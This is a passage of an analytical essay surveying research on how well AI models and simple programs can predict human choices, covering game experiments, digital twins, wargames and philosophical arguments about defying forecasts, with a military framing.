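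The researchers' explanation for how people compete with the network is the best support for human unpredictability in these experiments. They think players follow a simple rule for a few rounds, such as "after a win, play what would have beaten my last move", then abruptly switch to another. Because the network has just learned the old rule, the player briefly gains an advantage. The details are uncertain, since the method for detecting these switches raised many false alarms in simulations. Each player also seems to draw on a limited set of rules, which a program with a longer memory might learn too. On average, players still lost despite switching rules.

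All three programs started each match with no record of the opponent, so their scores probably understate what a modern system could do with data from earlier games. Even general-purpose language models have become good at exploiting patterns in an opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against the same fifteen computer opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, none of them among today's strongest models, won more often than the people did. People eventually exploited the easier opponents about as well as these models, but took longer to find the pattern. The people and all four models failed against the most complex fixed-rule opponent.

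The researchers then used an automated search to write short programs that forecast each player's next move. The forecasts beat the one-in-three accuracy expected from random play for both people and language models, so an AI left to choose for itself doesn't randomise perfectly either. The people and the models played bots with fixed habits, not each other, and such a bot is easier to predict than a person trying to hide their habits. Much larger models of human behaviour have been trained on many kinds of decision.

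### Players who come close to equilibrium

Some people randomise well. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, found that volunteers came close to random play against computers that could not be exploited, contrary to most earlier results. The best evidence for this comes from professional sport.

A tennis server can aim to either side of the receiver. If serves to the left won more points, the server should aim left more often, and the receiver would start to expect it. At equilibrium, serves to both sides should therefore win equally often. Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), using ten matches between top men, and the win rates fitted the theory. But the players switched sides more often than random play would, as Zenith's listeners did. Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) used a larger sample that included women and juniors,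 and found no excess switching. In the largest re-test, *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (2023), Gauriot, Page and Wooders examined nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) did the same for 1,417 football penalties. Kickers scored most of the time when the goalkeeper dived the wrong way: 95% on their weaker side and 93% on their stronger side. When the goalkeeper guessed correctly, they scored 58% on the weaker side and 70% on the stronger. Let p be the share of kicks to the weaker side. The goalkeeper has no reason to prefer either dive when both lead to the same scoring rate:

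$$58.3p + 92.9(1-p) = 95.0p + 69.9(1-p)$$

This gives p of about 38.5%, and the kickers' actual share was 40.0%. In theory, goalkeepers should dive to the kicker's weaker side 42.0% of the time, and they did so 42.3% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also found no sign that a player's previous choices predicted the next one, and reached similar results in a later collection of more than 9,000 kicks.

This result rules out any claim that people can't randomise at all. But these are some of the best players in the world making one familiar choice against human opponents, and the skill may not carry over to other choices. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professionals also played close to equilibrium in a card game modelled on penalties. Wooders re-examined the data in 2010 and found that players who had used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended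 to use it too rarely in the second. They were balancing the totals, so their later choices depended on their earlier ones, which wouldn't happen if they were choosing at random.

A player with equal win rates may still have patterns that opponents haven't yet profited from much. A footballer takes few penalties a season, which is too little data to reveal a subtle habit. A long war or a daily patrol schedule gives an opponent much more data.

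### Erratic escape, and rats that stop playing the odds

Some animals flee along erratic paths. Some moths, for example, loop and dive when they hear a bat. P. M. Driver and D. A. Humphries called this protean behaviour, after Proteus, the Greek god who changed shape to avoid capture. In *Protean Defence by Prey Animals* (1970) they argued that it evolved because predators find it hard to learn a response to it. Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to people in *Protean Primates* (1997), arguing that competition had given our ancestors a capacity for unpredictability that laboratory tests miss if they just ask people to imitate a coin. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found some support for this in 1992, when people in their study produced more nearly random sequences playing matching pennies against each other than following an instruction to be random.

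A moth has an easier task than a person playing 300 rounds, though, because it needs to stay unpredictable for only a second or two, against a bat that has no record of that moth's earlier escapes.

Rats can keep randomising for longer. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo et al., 2014), rats chose between two options while a computer tried to predict their choices, and they received a reward when it failed. Against weaker predictors, the rats used the history of the game to try to outguess the program. When a strong predictor beat this approach, they switched to nearly random choices and ignored which option had recently been rewarded. Dyson and colleagues describe a similar result in rhesus monkeys, which played close to equilibrium in matching pennies when the computer adjusted to their choices but drifted away from it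 when the computer played at random.

So pressure from a good predictor can make an animal less predictable. This makes it harder for an AI to profit from an opponent's habits, but the opponent gains only protection against being exploited.

There is little evidence that people respond in the same way. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, studied nine people who played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with each pair playing three games. They counted the distinct phrases that a standard compression method split each sequence of moves into. More repetitive sequences have fewer phrases. The highest count when people had played against a random computer was 84. Six of the 216 sequences from the human games exceeded that, and none went above 86.

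Nearly all the human games therefore stayed within the old range, and a record tends to rise with more attempts anyway. Kim and colleagues found that after one player countered the other's favourite recent move, the other's choices usually became more even. However, the link was about as strong when they shifted the two players' move histories out of step. The real timing made a difference only in stretches where a player's recent moves were clearly lopsided. The study had nine participants, so this finding is only a lead for further research.

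### Emotion mostly adds pattern

Rock-paper-scissors experiments suggest that emotion makes people easier to predict, not more random. Players have more regular habits after losing than after winning, and Forder and Dyson (2016), in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, found that players' decisions after a loss were relatively fast and inflexible. Changing the value of wins and losses affected how often people repeated a winning move but not how often they abandoned a losing one. Arai's online players also responded faster after losses than after wins. A frustrated player seems to think less and fall back on a habit, which a learning program can exploit.

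Sensitivity to other people's emotions may help players. Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, gave players a set of psychological tests. Those who scored higher on a cluster of abilities that included recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, spatial reasoning and following long chains of "she believes that he thinks" tended to play better against changing bots and human opponents. Most of the tests predicted little by themselves. Even if the result holds up, it shows people getting better at reading an opponent, which doesn't make them harder to predict.

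The best evidence that arousal can make behaviour less predictable comes from rats. Tervo and colleagues could switch the rats' random choosing on and off by altering signals from the locus coeruleus, a part of the brain that releases noradrenaline, a chemical associated with arousal and stress. Some kinds of arousal may therefore weaken habits. But the rats started choosing randomly after a predictor had repeatedly beaten them, and they then ignored recent wins and losses, whereas frustrated people overreact to losses.

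None of these experiments put people in a rage or in fear for their lives, so they can't show how extreme emotion affects predictability. A commander who loses control for the first time may well do something that an enemy's model failed to forecast. But the model would have failed because the enemy was short of data, and the enemy would have more the next time.

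## How accurately AI models forecast human choices

The programs that beat people at rock-paper-scissors each learned one opponent's habits in one game. Researchers have since trained much larger models on records of many kinds of decisions, some covering hundreds of thousands of people. These models predict the choices of groups well, and they are improving. They are much worse at predicting how one person's choices will differ from another's, and on many questions a guess made without any information about the person is at least as accurate.

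Forecasts about groups and about individuals would both be useful in a war. An enemy needs to know how people usually behave to estimate how many conscripts will surrender after a month under siege, but needs to know something about a particular general to guess whether that general will attack on Tuesday.

### One-off games between strangers

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how people play simple strategic games. In each game, two players each chose between two options, and a grid showed how many points each player would get from each of the four possible outcomes. The 4,673 American participants played up to 20 games, each against a different stranger, and didn't learn the result of any individual game. They made 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games.

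Zhu and colleagues then checked how well existing theories could forecast the share of people who picked each option. The best-known theory is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone. It assumes that both players reason perfectly and expect each other to. A more realistic model assumes that players dislike risk and think only one step ahead, treating the opponent as someone who chooses at random. It also assumes that they make mistakes, and make more of them when the two options look about equally good:

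$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]}}$$

Here p(A) is the chance that a player chooses A, EU is how good each option looks to the player on average, and η is how strongly the player responds to the difference in EU. When η is 0, the player is equally likely to choose either option, and as η becomes very large, the player nearly always chooses the one that looks better.

The score for each theory is its completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over random guessing that it attains. "Achievable" means whatever a neural network, a flexible program that learns directly from the data, managed on the same games:

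$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the network}}$$

The Nash equilibrium scored 22% and the more realistic model scored 82%. A third model, which let the players' error rates and depth of reasoning vary from game to game, scored 97%.

The 97% figure describes how well the model forecasts the share of players who make each choice, not how often it predicts an individual's choice correctly. If 60% of players choose A in some game, a model that forecasts exactly 60% has made no error, but anyone who uses it to guess a single player's choice will be right only 60% of the time. The figure is also measured against a neural network, which makes errors of its own.

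In the third model, people usually took the better option in simple games, but their choices depended less on the payoffs in complicated ones. For example, if A looks two points better than B, the formula gives a 73% chance of choosing A when η is 0.5, but only 55% when η is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues could estimate how error-prone players would be from the grid alone. It helped to know how many steps of reasoning a game required, how awkward the trade-offs between the options were, and how unequally the game treated the two players.

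They combined these features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with about a thousand new people. Players took longer and were less sure of their answers in games that scored higher on the index, though both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. As before, payoffs had less influence on their choices in the more complex games.

People depart from rational play in regular ways that a model can learn, which weakens the idea that irrationality makes them unpredictable to a machine. A single player's choice in a confusing game is harder to predict because it is closer to random, but this also means the player often misses the better option, as does a guard who flips a coin to choose between a rich site and a poor one.

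Zhu and colleagues also used only games with at least one equilibrium in which both players make a fixed choice. That excludes matching pennies and every other game in which a player has to randomize, which are the games that matter most here. The 97% figure therefore doesn't measure how well AI can forecast people who are trying to be unpredictable.

### Centaur and its critics

Other researchers have tried to build one model for every kind of decision. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model that they had trained further on a dataset called Psych-101. It describes 160 psychology experiments in plain English and includes more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Given the description of an experiment and a participant's earlier responses, Centaur predicts the next response. It outperformed the specialised models psychologists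 had built for each task.

Centaur's critics accept most of that. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining the mind that produces it, since it contains no account of memory, attention or learning. This is a serious criticism of a scientific theory, but an enemy who only wants a forecast can ignore it.

Another of their points bears more directly on conflict. A theory of memory would rule out people remembering a long list better than a short one, but Centaur would learn that pattern as readily as the true one if it appeared in the data. Centaur therefore has no built-in knowledge of people to keep its forecasts sensible when a situation is unlike anything in its training set. Orr and colleagues also doubt that the comparison with people was quite fair, because many participants saw pictures and had limited time, while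 Centaur received a written description.

Later evidence partly eases the worry about new situations. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data, and it still forecast people's behavior better than the model it was built from.

### Why assistants forecast people worse

That test appears in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026), which introduced Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Its tasks range from gambling and learning to moral dilemmas and word puzzles.

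The researchers measured the probability that a language model had assigned to each response that people actually gave. They tested three families of openly available models, comparing each base model with the assistants that developers had made from it by post-training. The most accurate was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose average score was equivalent to giving the actual response a probability of about 21%. This average combines tasks of very different difficulty. A probability of 21% would be very good when people can choose any word, but worse than chance when they have only two options.

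In Alibaba's Qwen family, newer base models forecast people's choices better than older ones. Post-training made the models worse at this in almost every comparison, whether developers trained them to follow instructions, reason step by step or interpret images. The loss has also grown. For models trained to follow instructions, Binz and colleagues measured a loss of 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A difference of 0.2 counts as small on this scale.

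Assistants may forecast worse partly because they are overconfident, putting nearly all their probability on one answer when people's answers vary. But overconfidence alone would not explain why their top answer matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards correct answers and so overwrites what the base model had learned about the mistakes people make. The loss was largest in tasks involving reasoning and language.

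Further training after the base stage can improve a model's forecasts instead of worsening them. Centaur was trained further on human behaviour, which improved its forecasts for unfamiliar experiments by 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is larger than the loss in any Qwen generation.

People who judge how well AI predicts human behaviour by chatting with an assistant will therefore probably underestimate it. Lopez, Elkus and the other defenders of human unpredictability mostly treat AI as one kind of system. A military that wanted to forecast people's choices would do better to start with a base model and train it on records of what people do. The effects are small, though, and the largest base model in the study is much weaker than today's strongest systems.

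### Games that nobody had played before

Good forecasts of people's choices in familiar games would be little help against an opponent in a new situation. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) sets up an unusually strict test of forecasts in new situations.

Manning and Horton started from a game in which two players each ask for a number of points between 11 and 20. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote descriptions of players who reason to different depths, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each one, and chose the blend that best matched the choices of real players in an old experiment, who numbered fewer than 200.

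The researchers then varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the condition for winning it. This produced 883,320 different games, almost all of which were surely new. They drew 1,500 at random and paid people to play them. The simulated players had been created months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results.

On average, the blend gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did with no special instructions. The ratio was 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium and 1.48 against a standard model of players who reason to different depths. The blend's lead was similar whether only one player or both could win the bonus.

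Manning and Horton also compared the blend with a forecast that gives every number the same chance. Its lead shrank to 1.22, so the other three forecasts all did worse than the equal-chance forecast. The scoring heavily penalises confident mistakes, and both the theories and the plain chatbot made many of them. The number the blend rated most likely was right for 24% of people, and one of its top three was right for 53%. With between 5 and 20 numbers to choose from, a random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

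This is some of the better evidence that people are hard to predict in new strategic situations, but the forecasts came from GPT-4o, a 2024 assistant given a few hundred words of advice. A forecast that is right a quarter of the time, when a blind guess would be right one time in eleven, would be useful in many contests, even if it looks weak next to 97% completeness.

### Forecasting one person

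Researchers forecast an individual's choices by building a digital twin. They give a language model a long record of that person's answers and ask it to reply to new questions as the person would.

Perfect accuracy is too much to expect, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The usual benchmark is test-retest consistency, which is how often people repeat their answers when asked again a few weeks later. This is a practical ceiling, but a forecaster can in principle exceed it. Suppose Carol would say yes to a question on 80% of days. Her answers on two different days will match only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for two yeses plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two noes), but a forecaster who knows her well and always guesses yes will be right 80% of the time.

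In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built AI twins of 2,058 Americans, who each spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on their personality, politics, reasoning and attitudes to money. The researchers then tested the twins on classic experiments about biased judgement and on a set of shopping decisions. The twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the 81.7% accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

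That figure makes the twins look more accurate than they are, because the scoring gives partial credit for near misses and even random answers scored 59.2%. The twins closed only about 56% of the gap between random guessing and how consistently people matched their own answers.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants also completed surveys and played games for money. An early version of this work became well known for AI twins that matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own. In the current version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, twins based on both interviews and surveys gave the same answer as their human on 72.8% of questions from the General Social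 Survey, a long-running American opinion poll. People matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins did about 92% as well.

But always guessing the most common answer, without knowing who was replying, was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% as good as the people themselves. The personal data added the remaining 13.5 percentage points. Twins built from a random fifth of each two-hour interview were only about two points less accurate than those built from all of it. Twins given only a person's age, sex, race and similar facts were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer.

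Personal data did not improve predictions in the money games, where participants decided how much to share with a stranger, whether to trust one, and whether to cooperate when cheating paid better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The twins failed to predict these choices even though the participants were consistent. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, and those who had been generous the first time were mostly generous again.

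### The average answer

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (August 2026) argued that this is a general problem. They rescored twins from four earlier projects against a very simple baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average of everyone else's answers. The baseline did better every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, with the largest gap on the Twin-2K-500 experiments.

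| Test | Guess with no personal information | AI with personal data | People's own repeat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 experiments, as rescored by Ahn and colleagues | 75.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% |
| Opinion survey, Park and colleagues | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Money games, Park and colleagues (average error, so lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

To find out what the twins were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. The Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, so the researchers could split the deviation further, into a stable part that appeared both times and noise that didn't. About 61% of the variation was stable and 39% was noise.

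The noise is the closest these studies come to measuring human randomness, although it also includes misreadings, boredom and changes of mind. No profile of a person's lasting traits could predict it. But most of what the twins missed was in the stable part. They explained about 5% of the variation in people's deviations, while a perfect profile could have explained 61%.

Nearly all of the stable part was specific to the question, rather than a general tendency such as giving high answers to everything. Someone might be careful with money and careless about vaccines, and stay that way for months. The twins recovered about a tenth of these specific differences, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. The rock-paper-scissors programs relied on the same kind of evidence.

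A twin's performance depends heavily on the subject. It picked up a fair amount of what made each person different on ten questions about government policy, but almost nothing on the other 29. This probably explains why Park and colleagues got better results from an opinion survey than from games. An AI can infer a good deal about someone's political views from their other political views, but it can't yet tell from a questionnaire who will take a gamble or break a promise, which is closer to what an enemy would want to know about a commander.

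The best result for digital twins comes from a study of German households, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which used a panel survey that has run for 41 years and wasn't designed for building twins. The best twins reached 78.8% accuracy. The best correlation between twins and people was 0.59, which measures how well the twins predict who will score higher than whom. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on 19 new studies and found a correlation of only about 0.2. The German twins were tested on questions from the same survey that was used to build them, so the answers they were built from were probably more informative about the answers they had to predict.

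Personal profiles helped least in Psych-201. Binz and colleagues gave their models each participant's age, sex, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire scores, when available. This changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. In many of these experiments, the model could already see the participant's earlier choices in the session, so a profile may have added little information.

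In the comparison by Ahn and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than the older GPT-4.1 at picking up individual differences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that digital twins, which are simulations of individual people, could reproduce the average result of an experiment but gave little indication of which people would differ from it. Newer models and fuller profiles didn't reliably help.

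### Too sensible to be human

The twins tend to err by being too rational, as defenders of human unpredictability would expect. In one Twin-2K-500 task, participants guessed a series of outcomes when one outcome was more likely than the other. The best strategy is to guess the more likely outcome every time. All the twins did this, but only about 30% of people did. Many people instead vary their guesses to match the odds, which makes them right less often.

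Another question was whether to take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of their twins. The twins also sometimes erred by giving answers that were too accurate. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right number.

An enemy that relied on an assistant like this would expect its opponents to be calmer and better informed than they are. This error supports the first premise of the argument for human unpredictability, at least for this kind of AI. But it is weak evidence of a lasting advantage, because the neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained on human play learned that people make mistakes and where to expect them.

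Retraining doesn't always solve the problem either. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' choices in the money games, its average error fell to 0.24. But it now predicted the same choice for almost everybody, so it was no better at capturing differences between individuals, and it overestimated how generous people were.

### A wargame with 214 experts

Few of these experiments involve people with any knowledge of war. One exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

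The experts worked in 48 teams, advising an American president on a standoff between a US aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and the teams had to decide what to do next. The language models played the same game separately, each simulating a team of six people and their discussion.

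The models' overall behaviour looked a lot like the experts'. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could have missed some real differences, so these counts probably overstate the similarity. The oldest model came closest, which fits the later finding that assistants have become less human-like, but three models and one game are weak evidence for that trend.

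The models were bad at playing particular kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues varied the ages, sexes and careers of the simulated players, and it made no significant difference to what the teams did. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no difference either. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, even when instructed to argue.

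Real teams did differ, and they were fairly consistent. Of the human teams whose first move was aggressive, 94% were aggressive in the second, compared with 65% of those whose first move lowered tensions. An observer could therefore have learned something about a team's second move from its first, without using its members' biographies.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Current models write far better dialogue and would probably play a pacifist differently from a sociopath. But acting out a stereotype is easier than forecasting a real person, and the more recent work on twins suggests that forecasting is still a problem.

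### From questionnaires to crises

Almost all participants in these studies answered honestly, as far as anyone knows, and had nothing to gain by misleading the model. A commander who suspects that an enemy is forecasting his choices has good reason to behave differently, though he may not always be able to defeat the forecast.

The stakes were tiny too. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a good choice could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. Manning and Horton paid an average bonus of $23, but only to one player in a hundred. When more depends on the result, people may think harder, which could make them more rational and so easier for an assistant to forecast, but they may also panic. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

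The rarity of a situation is probably the biggest obstacle to forecasting what people will do in it. The simple method that beat the twins needs other people's answers to the same question, and Zhu and colleagues could train their network because thousands of people had played similar games. Nuclear crises are few, and no two are alike, so there is no reliable average answer to use. In Manning and Horton's study, which is a better guide to such cases, the AI beat a blind guess but was wrong about most people.

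Secrecy gives a commander only limited protection, because an enemy who can't get him to answer 500 questions could still model him from existing records. Kinzinger and Hartmann made useful twins from data collected for other purposes, and politicians and generals leave long public records. Speeches would presumably help most in predicting opinions, while past decisions would be more revealing if the next decision resembles them.

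The studies show that base models are clearly getting better at forecasting what people typically do, and that training on human behaviour improves them further. Groups such as armies, markets or crowds of refugees should therefore become easier to forecast, if anyone builds models for the purpose. There is no comparable trend for individuals. The higher ratio in the new version of the study by Park and colleagues may be a sign of improvement, but the model wasn't necessarily the only thing that changed between versions, and the twins still couldn't usefully predict who would cooperate.

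An opponent that can bet often doesn't need very accurate forecasts to benefit. SEER won only 53.3% of its rounds of matching pennies and still finished hundreds of pennies ahead. An enemy can make thousands of similar bets on supply runs, patrol routes and radio habits, and keep a record of how each one turned out. But for a single decision to attack or hold back, a forecast that is right 53% of the time is hardly better than a coin flip.

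## Whether someone who knows of a forecast can always defeat it

The people in those studies had no reason to defy a forecast, and most of them probably didn't know anyone was making one. A commander who learns what the enemy expects can do something else. If that always worked, some human unpredictability would survive any improvement in AI. Philosophers and economists have argued about versions of this idea since the 1950s. It holds under some conditions, but none of them requires the one being predicted to be emotional, irrational or human.

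### Scriven's proof

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that people can sometimes make a correct forecast of their behaviour impossible without ever hearing it. Suppose a general must march by the north road or the south road tomorrow, and an enemy analyst has a file of information from which to work out which. The proof needs three premises:

1. The general can take either road, must take one of them, and chooses rationally.
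2. The general cares more about surprising the analyst than about taking the better road. If the north road is worth 5 when the analyst expects it and the south road is worth 3, surprise must be worth more than 2.
3. The general knows what is in the analyst's file, and has time to work out what it implies before marching.

Now suppose the file implies that the general will go north. The general can work this out too, and so goes south, and would likewise go north if the file implied south. Either way the forecast is false, so a file of true information can't imply any forecast, and the analyst has to guess.

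Scriven offers a demonstration to readers who suspect that the proof assumes free will. Someone announces which way Scriven will turn his head, left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each announcement has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that he has never defied the psychologist's forecast is less than one in a thousand.

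It is much harder to know what is in the file. If an aide secretly tells the analyst that the general has guessed the file's contents and plans to defy them, the analyst can forecast the defiance. Scriven accepts this, but points out that acting on the forecast may expose the source. He advises a predictor with secret information to save it until there is a lot to gain.

Scriven also calculates how much more defying a forecast gains than choosing at random. With n options, a guesser is right about a random choice one time in n, so perfect defiance gains an extra 1/n of the value of surprise. That is half the value with two roads and a tenth with ten. With many options, someone who can't be sure what the enemy knows therefore loses little by rolling a die instead.

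### A race to finish calculating

The analyst might foresee the defiance and reverse the forecast, but the general can work out the reversal too. However many times the analyst reverses the forecast, the general will defy the final one. Lewis and Richardson accepted this in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), but they objected to what Scriven had assumed about the time the calculations take.

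The analyst must be able to finish the forecast, or a failed forecast shows only that this analyst was too slow. The general must also be able to finish working out what the analyst will predict, or the general has no definite prediction to defy. But the analyst has to work through the general's reasoning, which includes working through the analyst's, so the more calculation one of them does, the more the other may need.

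Suppose, for simplicity, that to finish their calculations, an analyst and a general each need at least one more computing step than the other has. An analyst with 1,001 steps can finish against a general with 1,000, but a general with 1,002 could have finished against that analyst. With a big enough computer, either can beat any given opponent, but they can't both finish in the same contest.

Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that the general and the analyst can both finish, an assumption they call the Compatibility Premise. Letting the general wait as long as necessary doesn't fix the proof, because the analyst can then wait too, and if they can't both finish, neither will ever stop.

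This objection looks sound, which is bad for a person facing an AI. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) points out that a predictor may need only slightly more computing power than whatever it predicts. The predictor can also seal its forecast in an envelope and open it afterwards to show that it predicted correctly.

A person can't duplicate a modern model's forecast by hand. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, has 70 billion parameters and performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every word it processes. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 4,000 years per word. To satisfy Scriven's conditions, a general would need a copy of the enemy's model, the enemy's data and a comparable computer, and would then be using one AI to defy another.

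In practice, a commander can often guess what the enemy expects without reproducing the enemy's calculation. But if the guess is wrong, doing the opposite of what was guessed may be what the enemy forecast.

### Public forecasts and secret ones

Even a forecast that everyone hears can come true if it allows for their reaction. Suppose a candidate would win 62% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but sympathy for the underdog lowers that share by 0.2 points for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 62%, the candidate will get 59.6%. If the pollster instead publishes 60%, the candidate's share will fall by two points to 60%, as forecast.

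Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, and Herbert Simon did the same for elections that year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains their method. Let P be the public forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have heard it. The forecaster needs a number P* for which

$$R(P^*) = P^*$$

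Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that P* exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. To find P*, however, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on very limited data.

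Scriven objects that a small change in a forecast can cause a large change in how people vote. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote, but a tenth of the electorate will switch to the opponent if the forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a result of 45%, and any other forecast produces 55%, so no published forecast can be right.

In the extreme case, a defiant general choosing between two roads always takes the one he is told is less likely. An honest public forecast can then succeed only if it gives each road a 50% chance and he responds by tossing a coin. Crowds rarely react so abruptly, so an AI that publishes forecasts about refugees or markets could often allow for their response, but it could not do so if it announced its forecast to a determined individual.

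Military forecasters usually keep their forecasts secret. *Self-Prediction*, an encyclopedia article, suggests that a predictor could avoid the problem by working in a dungeon or on a distant planet, with no way to tell the subject in time. But a forecast is useful in war only if someone acts on it, and the action can reveal the forecast. Scriven gives the example of a driver whose insurer refuses to cover him. The driver infers that the insurer expects another accident, so he may drive more carefully and prove the forecast wrong. Similarly, if enemy troops keep appearing on the road a general was about to take, he will eventually conclude that someone is forecasting his moves.

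### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

When two opponents are both learning, each one's attempt to use a forecast gives the other something new to learn from. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that in some games this prevents perfectly rational players from ever both learning to predict each other. To count as predicting, a player only has to estimate roughly how likely each of the opponent's moves is, not name the next one.

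Foster and Young illustrate the problem with a game of matching pennies played for snacks. If both coins show heads, Bob buys Alice an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If they differ, Alice buys Bob a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose Alice is confident that Bob will show tails. She shows tails herself. If Bob predicts well, he expects this and shows heads, so her forecast was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. But a strictly rational player chooses at random only when both options look *exactly* equally good. If Bob thinks that Alice will show heads with probability 0.127, he is indifferent only if

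$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink Coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

where u measures how much he likes each outcome. If his tastes could fall anywhere within a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. The same goes for any other forecast he might reach, because only finitely many histories of play are possible by a given round. So at least one player must be predicting badly.

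That argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, showing that under certain conditions, with probability one, at least one of two players never learns to predict the other. The result assumes that the game is close to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium strategy uses all the available actions. It also assumes that small private differences in the payoffs, fixed before play begins, keep each player unsure of what the other wants. Finally, both players must be perfectly rational and see every past move, and have no other source of information about each other.

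This gives people less protection than it might seem. The theorem doesn't rule out that the machine learns to predict the person and only the person fails. Foster and Young say only that forecasts are badly off "a positive fraction of the time", which could be small. An outsider may also see regular averages even when the players can't predict each other. For instance, if both always make the best reply to the other's past frequencies, their long-run frequencies approach equilibrium.

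The theorem's conditions also describe people poorly. The people who switched after losing at rock-paper-scissors were not perfectly rational, and simple programs learned to exploit them. The proof assumes players who always take the better option, however small the difference, which seems to fit machines better than people. The theorem also doesn't cover spying, because it assumes the players learn only from each other's moves.

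### Facts that no one can copy

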